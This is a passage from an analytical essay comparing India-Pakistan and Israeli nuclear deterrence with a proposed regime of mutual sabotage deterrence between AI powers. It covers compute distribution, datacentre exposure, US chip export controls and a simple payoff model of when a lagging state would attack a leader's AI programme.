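In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Kashmir. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review 127* (2019), India responded on 26 February with air strikes on suspected camps of the militant group Jaish-e-Muhammad at Balakot, well inside undisputed Pakistani territory. Pakistan launched air strikes the next day, shot down an Indian aircraft and captured the pilot. Indian air defences also shot down an Indian helicopter by mistake.

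India avoided Pakistani military bases, and Pakistan said it had deliberately bombed open ground near Indian ones. Pakistan returned the pilot of the downed Indian aircraft on 1 March, which gave both governments a way to stop. The crisis could easily have ended differently if he had died. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, later wrote that an Indian official had told him Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons, and he credited American telephone calls with preventing a disaster. No public evidence confirms the preparations.

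### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. For the first time in a crisis with Pakistan, India suspended the treaty that divides the rivers of the Indus basin. Then, on 7 May, it struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups, including two in cities deep in Pakistani Punjab, but did not strike Pakistani military targets.

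Pakistan said it shot down six Indian jets that day. The Stimson Center finds evidence for up to four, and the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* gives the same number. India has refused to say how many it lost. India reported waves of Pakistani drones over the next two nights and responded by attacking Pakistani air-defence radars. Pakistan publicly denied sending the drones, so India's counterattack looked to many Pakistanis like fresh aggression.

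The fighting became much more intense on the night of 9 May. India attacked at least 11 military sites, including airbases, radars and command posts, and Pakistan fired ballistic missiles and larger drones at Indian bases. Commercial satellite images show damage from the Indian missiles but almost none from Pakistan's attacks.

Even so, both sides limited the fighting. Neither sent crewed aircraft into the other's airspace. Their ground forces exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir and did not try to take permanent control of each other's posts there. Their navies did not fight. There is minimal evidence for rumours that India hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, and the Indian air force denied doing so. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died in total, more than 50 of them in firing near the Line of Control.

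India hit Nur Khan airbase, which is just over a mile from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations, according to BusinessWorld. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the attack left his country "no option but to retaliate". But India had apparently intercepted a Pakistani ballistic missile near the town of Sirsa earlier that night, so each government could believe that the other had escalated first.

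American officials became alarmed before the airbase attacks. Vice-President JD Vance, who had called the war "none of our business" on 8 May, phoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, the next day after receiving new intelligence. The Stimson Center suggests that the United States may have seen Pakistan preparing missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons, but nobody outside government knows whether it did.

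On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. About three hours later, the defence minister said that no meeting was scheduled. Meanwhile, Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, was talking to Pakistan's army chief about a ceasefire. If Pakistan meant the announcement to speed up American mediation, it was using a catalytic tactic 27 years after it had supposedly given up that posture. That would support Krepon's objection.

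Pakistan's director of military operations then called his Indian counterpart on the hotline between their headquarters, but at first got no answer. The two generals agreed that afternoon to stop fighting. President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire and credited American mediation, but India insisted that the two countries had reached it between themselves.

### Competing readings of 2025

*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials. Many on the Indian side believe the fighting proved that India can punish Pakistan with conventional weapons without starting a nuclear war. Modi called such retaliation a "new normal" and said India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail". Pakistani officials say that their counterattack denied India this freedom and that deterrence held.

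McClafferty sees the crisis as an intense case of the stability-instability paradox, the idea that rivals who feel sure of avoiding nuclear war become more willing to fight smaller wars. Many Pakistani experts dislike this description because their country's nuclear threats are meant to prevent conventional war too. One interviewee called the gap between the two accounts "one of the most alarming elements" of the crisis, since both sides may take greater risks next time. The interviews are good evidence of what people in each country now believe, but they cannot show what either government would have done if the fighting had continued.

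India fired missiles at Pakistani airbases and stopped a few hours later without provoking nuclear use. This does not show that it could send tanks towards Lahore with the same result, and Pakistan built the Nasr missile to meet that kind of attack. Pakistan's nuclear threat did not deter missile strikes, but it may well have helped to deter an invasion, so Narang's claim about asymmetric escalation still holds in a weaker form.

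The crisis is also an incomplete test of Clary and Narang's argument. There is no good evidence that India attacked nuclear weapons, and Pakistan did not use any. But India weakened Pakistan's air defences and cratered a runway at Sargodha, a base large enough for Pakistan to disperse nuclear-capable aircraft within it. A Pakistani commander would have had trouble telling limited punishment from preparation for a disarming strike. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that the Nur Khan attack did not target nuclear facilities, and one said striking there was meant to show that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan.

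It is equally hard to know what ended the fighting. India had done visible damage, Pakistan could say it had hit back, the United States was pressing both to stop, and each further round would have increased the nuclear danger. All of these favoured a ceasefire, so nobody can say which was essential. American officials also helped to end the crises of 1999 and 2019, so since the tests the two countries have never fought on this scale and had to stop without outside help.

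Pakistan has since invested in conventional rockets and cruise missiles, including one with a range of up to 700 kilometres, according to War on the Rocks. These weapons would let it answer an Indian missile strike without making a nuclear threat. In Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn*, the American scholar Elizabeth Threlkeld says such changes may reduce the pressure for deliberate nuclear use but raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. She expects deeper strikes and less time to decide, and thinks Washington may find it harder to help.

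### Deterrence before the 1998 tests

India and Pakistan had undeclared nuclear arsenals for about a decade before 1998. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but called the test peaceful, and Pakistan denied having a bomb. By the late 1980s, each government had good reason to think the other could assemble nuclear weapons quickly.

The American political scientist Devin Hagerty argued in *The Consequences of Nuclear Proliferation* (1998) that the mere possibility of nuclear retaliation was enough to deter war between India and Pakistan. His main case is the crisis of 1990, when an uprising in Kashmir led both countries to move troops and exchange threats. Neither had tested a modern weapon or built anything like the forces McNamara described. But neither could be confident of destroying all the other's weapons in a surprise attack, as in Wu's account of China's early arsenal, and Hagerty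 concluded that the resulting risk of retaliation had made both governments cautious.

Sceptics, including the political scientist S. Paul Kapur, doubt that Indian leaders intended to attack in 1990, and if they did not, there was no attack to deter. The United States also sent Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, to both capitals that May, and tensions eased within weeks. Hagerty gives the hidden weapons more credit than Gates's visit. But Narang argues that the purpose of Pakistan's weapons was to bring in the Americans, so the weapons and the diplomacy may have worked together.

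A warning about a secret arsenal can also reach an adversary too late. During a tense Indian military exercise in January 1987, the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan told an Indian journalist that Pakistan had the bomb. A newspaper published the interview on 1 March, after both armies had started to pull back.

Some Indian documents support Hagerty's view that hidden weapons mattered. An official inquiry into the Kargil war revealed that, in the early 1990s, Indian intelligence analysts thought Pakistan's nuclear capability would limit how India could retaliate for attacks in Kashmir. But they also expected Pakistan to use this protection to continue those attacks. An arsenal that made full-scale war less likely may therefore have made smaller attacks more likely, as the open arsenals did later.

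In December 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, which let them reassure each other without admitting that they had nuclear weapons. They have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992. The agreement covers places such as reactors and enrichment plants, so it offers little protection to missiles or the airbases used by nuclear-capable aircraft.

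### Israel's unacknowledged arsenal

By most accounts, Israel has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, but it has never confirmed this. The historian Avner Cohen, in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) and *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010), calls this policy opacity: the state does not acknowledge its arsenal, but other governments are confident enough that it exists to change their behavior. Cohen traces the arrangement to a September 1969 meeting between President Richard Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir. Israel would not test or declare its weapons, and the United States would stop pressing Israel to give them up.

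Israel's refusal to confirm that it has nuclear weapons spared the United States an open quarrel with an ally and put less pressure on Arab governments to build their own. But Israel cannot easily threaten to use weapons it will not admit to having, or say which attacks would lead it to use them. In Cohen's account, the weapons are mainly a last resort against the country's destruction. He also objects that secrecy prevents Israeli citizens from debating the policy.

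Israel's arsenal did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking Israeli forces on 6 October 1973 in Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured six years earlier. Cohen recorded an Israeli official's recollection that, early in the war, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration and Meir refused. Some scholars think fear of Israel's bomb explains why the attackers did not aim to invade Israel itself. But Egypt's army would have been dangerously exposed beyond the range of its own anti-aircraft missiles, and President Anwar Sadat wanted a limited success that would restart diplomacy. Israel's weapons may have reinforced these limits without being the main reason for them.

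In 1991 Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads, although it had chemical weapons. Saddam Hussein may have feared nuclear retaliation from Israel, but the United States had also threatened Iraq with severe consequences if it used chemical weapons. Iran attacked Israel directly with hundreds of missiles and drones in 2024, and again during the June 2025 war.

These attacks show that Israel's arsenal does not prevent conventional bombardment, but not that opacity is the reason, since India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other in 2025 after both had declared their weapons. It is also unclear whether an openly declared Israeli arsenal would have deterred Egypt and Syria from attacking in 1973, because both had good reasons to think that Israel would not use nuclear weapons to keep Sinai or the Golan Heights.

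## Unequal vulnerability between AI powers

Nuclear rivals can differ greatly in strength and still share a weakness, because each has cities that the other might destroy. AI rivals may not share one, since one country can have a great deal of AI to lose and another almost none. The country with the most to lose may also be the hardest to attack, or the least able to retaliate. It therefore helps to consider separately what each side would lose, how exposed it is, and how well it can attack.

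### What each side would lose

The United States has by far the most AI to lose. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses customs records and other data to estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting the chips China makes itself. *US vs China*, a website that compiles published figures, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

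The leading models are much closer. The same website, drawing on Stanford's AI Index, puts the best American model 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. Such comparisons leave out models that laboratories keep to themselves. They are also a poor guide to what a country could do next, which depends more on computing power, because that limits how large a model it can train and how many copies it can run.

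Russia has little AI to lose. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to Dror Poleg's chart of models released up to August 2026.

### How exposed each side is

The United States hosts 5,427 datacentres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Many of these are unrelated to frontier AI, and the largest projects are still concentrated at a few sites. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI datacentre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Stanford HAI reports the same growth rate for the world's AI computing capacity since 2022. The largest site is therefore becoming a bigger target each year, though its share of the world's AI computing capacity is probably not growing.

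China has less computing power to attack than the United States and would find it harder to replace. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's datacentre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Smuggled chips may have supplied about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, though the estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

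The United States and China both depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI, which looks at the whole economy, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a war over Taiwan would damage Western AI more than Chinese AI, which seems to contradict this estimate, but they have in mind the most advanced AI chips, many of which China already cannot buy.

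### How well each side can attack

The ability to attack is spread more evenly than AI itself. Malware and bribed insiders cost far less than a datacentre. In a review for IAPS, Oscar Delaney lists possible Chinese attacks, including hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections. Russia could do the same, and European governments already accuse it of recruiting petty criminals for sabotage. Better AI will probably make the leader's hackers more effective, but a follower doesn't need the best hackers to get into a company with weak security.

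The United States can also hold back China's programme in a way that neither China nor Russia can match, because American law controls exports of most of the world's advanced AI chips. Export controls have some of the same effect as a maiming attack, but they are not one because they damage nothing.

On 19 November 2026 the United States extended these controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a datacentre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 H100s, and a company cannot avoid it by spreading the work over linked datacentres. Datacentres that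 already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there might be diverted.

Ten months earlier, Washington had moved in the opposite direction. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), officials began to consider licence applications for some advanced chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

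### A rook for a queen

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, the RAND critics of MAIM, use chess to explain why a state that is behind may be hard to deter. A player is usually glad to give up a rook to capture a queen, which is worth almost twice as much. Karl Mueller also uses this comparison in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues.

Suppose that the leader's AI programme is worth 100 and the follower's is worth 20.

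| | Leader has | Follower has | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| The follower attacks and the leader does not retaliate | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Each destroys the other's programme | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the two governments cared only about their own programmes, both would want to avoid the exchange in the last row. But a government that fears domination also cares about what its rival has. Suppose it values each unit its rival loses at k times a unit of its own. The exchange is then worth 100k − 20 to the follower, which gains if k is greater than 0.2. For a leader considering attacking first, the exchange is worth 20k − 100, so it gains only if k is greater than 5. If k is between 0.2 and 5, the threat of retaliation in kind restrains the leader but not the follower.

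Much of the argument about MAIM amounts to a disagreement about k. A follower that expects to lose its independence will put k well above 0.2. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will keep protecting the follower from conquest, k should be much lower. It could even be negative for a country that hopes to buy or copy the leader's AI.

Export controls reduce what the follower has to lose. If they cut the value of its programme from 20 to 10, the exchange becomes attractive once k passes 0.1. If the leader sold it enough chips to raise the value to 50, k would have to pass 0.5. Those chips would also help the follower to race, which is why CFR opposes selling them, but supporters of keeping China far behind should take into account that it would then have less to lose in an exchange.

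The leader's restraint has a limit too. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves as well as to deny them to others. If the leader believed its AI could block any retaliation, it would no longer see itself as risking 100 to destroy 20, and an attack would seem worthwhile at any k above zero.

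A country can rebuild, unlike a captured chess piece, which normally stays off the board. Suppose the United States recovers in one year and China takes longer because it cannot replace its chips. The exchange removes an American advantage of 80 for the first year. In each further year that China spends rebuilding, the American advantage is 100 instead of 80, so China is worse off by 20. If the gap matters equally every year, four such years cancel China's gain from the first. The exchange makes sense for China mainly if it believes the first year would have been decisive, or if it can keep attacking.

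### Russia and other states with little AI

For a country whose AI programme is worth 1, the exchange is worthwhile once k passes 0.01, so threatening to destroy that programme would do almost nothing to deter the country. Delaney thinks that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has no other way to compete. MAIM would give Russia considerable influence over a technology it cannot build. The vulnerability would not be mutual, however, because Russia would have little AI to lose. The United States would have to threaten something other than AI, and Russia's nuclear weapons would limit what the United States dared to threaten.

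Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war if sabotage and theft failed. This assumes that a government without those two options can only fight or wait. MAIM would reduce the danger of war by keeping sabotage possible.

The suggestion gives Russia a plausible motive, but it is less convincing that Russia would act on it. Mazarr's doubt that a country could hit enough AI sites without nuclear weapons applies to Russia too. If Russia went to war to stop American AI, it would therefore risk near-certain destruction, while waiting would risk domination that might never come. Russian leaders might still threaten such a war and hope that Washington backed down. They could also leave the sabotage to China, which would bear the blame.

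Russia could also sabotage American AI and make China look responsible. If the United States then retaliated against China, two countries with large AI programmes would be damaging each other, and Russia, which has no such programme, would benefit.

Most countries with little AI of their own, however, rent American or Chinese models and would suffer if those stopped working. They have good reason to fear a loss of control, but disabling the datacentres to prevent it would seriously disrupt their own banks, which run on them.

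### Reasons to copy or steal instead

A follower that can keep up with the leader has less need to attack it. Delaney points out that the United States may never gain a decisive lead if AI improves fairly slowly, or if China can keep stealing models even after AI starts to speed up research. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal a leading model now if it wanted to.

Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first, expecting China to put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AI built by a private laboratory. An attack would then stop research that China hoped to exploit. Consistent with this, Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

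Theft and sabotage can also conflict. A spy with access to a laboratory's network can copy its work for years, but if the spy uses that access to ruin a training run, investigators may discover the access and shut it off. A government that has penetrated a rival's laboratory therefore has something to lose by attacking, even if that government has no AI of its own.

A stolen model is useful only to a country with enough chips to run it. On Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, so it could run roughly seven times as many copies of the same model. In an intelligence recursion, those copies would do the research. American restrictions on chips therefore make theft a poorer substitute for sabotage. The November rule does so more than most because it limits the foreign datacentres where a Chinese company might have run a stolen model. The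 restrictions slow China down, but if they work well, they also weaken one of its best reasons not to sabotage American projects.

### Testing Delaney's estimate

Delaney multiplied three probabilities to estimate a chance of about 25 percent that MAIM slows AI: 70 percent that China expects to be disempowered, 60 percent that it then attacks, and 60 percent that the United States then backs down. He treats the three as "largely independent", but he also says that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

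Delaney can multiply his figures without assuming that the steps are independent, because he defines each figure as the probability of a step given the earlier ones. The difficulty is estimating them that way. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that American leaders are cautious and would back down if attacked, and a 40 percent chance that they are resolute and would not. China can partly tell which they are, so it attacks 80 percent of the time if they are cautious and 30 percent of the time if they are resolute. The overall chance of an attack is then 60 percent, which matches Delaney's estimate. But 80 percent of the attacks fall on cautious leaders, so the chance that the United States backs down once attacked is 80 percent rather than 60, and the probability of the whole chain is about 34 percent.

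Other connections would lower the result. Delaney thinks that a war over Taiwan would make attacks on American soil seem less outlandish, but a president already fighting China would probably be less willing to give way.

Delaney's definitions matter more than the dependence. He counts only attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, so his estimates imply a 42 percent chance of such a delay (70 percent of 60 percent), whatever the United States does next. The 25 percent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. MAIM works best if the United States expects sabotage and never begins to race, a possibility Delaney mentions but does not include in his figures. He also leaves out Russia, and including it would raise the chance that somebody attacks.

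### Which nuclear lessons carry over

China avoided attack for decades with a small nuclear force that might not have survived to retaliate. The risk of retaliation was enough because even a slight chance of losing a city outweighed most of what an attacker could gain. Those gains are not outweighed by a slight chance of losing a datacentre. The risk of retaliation should still deter missile strikes on a nuclear-armed country's AI projects, since the attacker would have to worry about how far the war might escalate. It does not deter covert sabotage, because an attacker who expects to remain hidden may see almost no chance of retaliation and will expect any retaliation to be mild.

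Pakistan shows how a weaker state can threaten to escalate early. A country behind in AI could likewise announce that it would treat a rival's recursion as a reason to use force. But an invading army is easy to see, whereas the leading country could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Pakistan's short-range missiles will also be about as useful next year as they are now, while the lagging country's ability to disrupt the leader could disappear within months. At the tenfold acceleration that Hendrycks and colleagues assume, a six-month lag would amount to five years of progress at the earlier pace. The lagging country would have to carry out its threat before the leader became too strong, which makes the threat more believable and the crisis more dangerous.

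The American refusal to accept nuclear vulnerability to China is the part that carries over best to AI. Washington never formally accepted that a few hundred Chinese warheads should limit its actions, and it has even less reason to accept that Chinese hackers should limit its AI. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the November rule, called the chips it was protecting "American Super Intelligence Technology" and promised to promote continued American leadership. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States may not want to give up a possible bid for dominance. The refusal changed little in the nuclear case because China could restore its ability to retaliate by building more missiles. If the United States gained a rapid lead in AI, China might not have time for an equivalent response.

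Opacity works less well in AI deterrence than in nuclear deterrence. Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons can deter because other governments are confident that they exist and would still work if Israel revealed them. A state might similarly hint that it has planted malware in its rival's laboratories. If it offers proof, the rival will find and remove the malware, but without proof the rival may decide that it is bluffing. The hint could still be useful because, as Delaney argued, the rival may stop trusting its own models.

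An attacker that cannot find all of a rival's warheads has a reason to hold back, since the ones it misses may be used against it. Secrecy about an AI project may have the opposite effect. A government that cannot see into a rival's laboratory may be unable to sabotage it, but has to allow for the possibility that the rival is getting closer to superintelligence each month. If it knows where the datacentre is, that uncertainty may be a reason to attack sooner.
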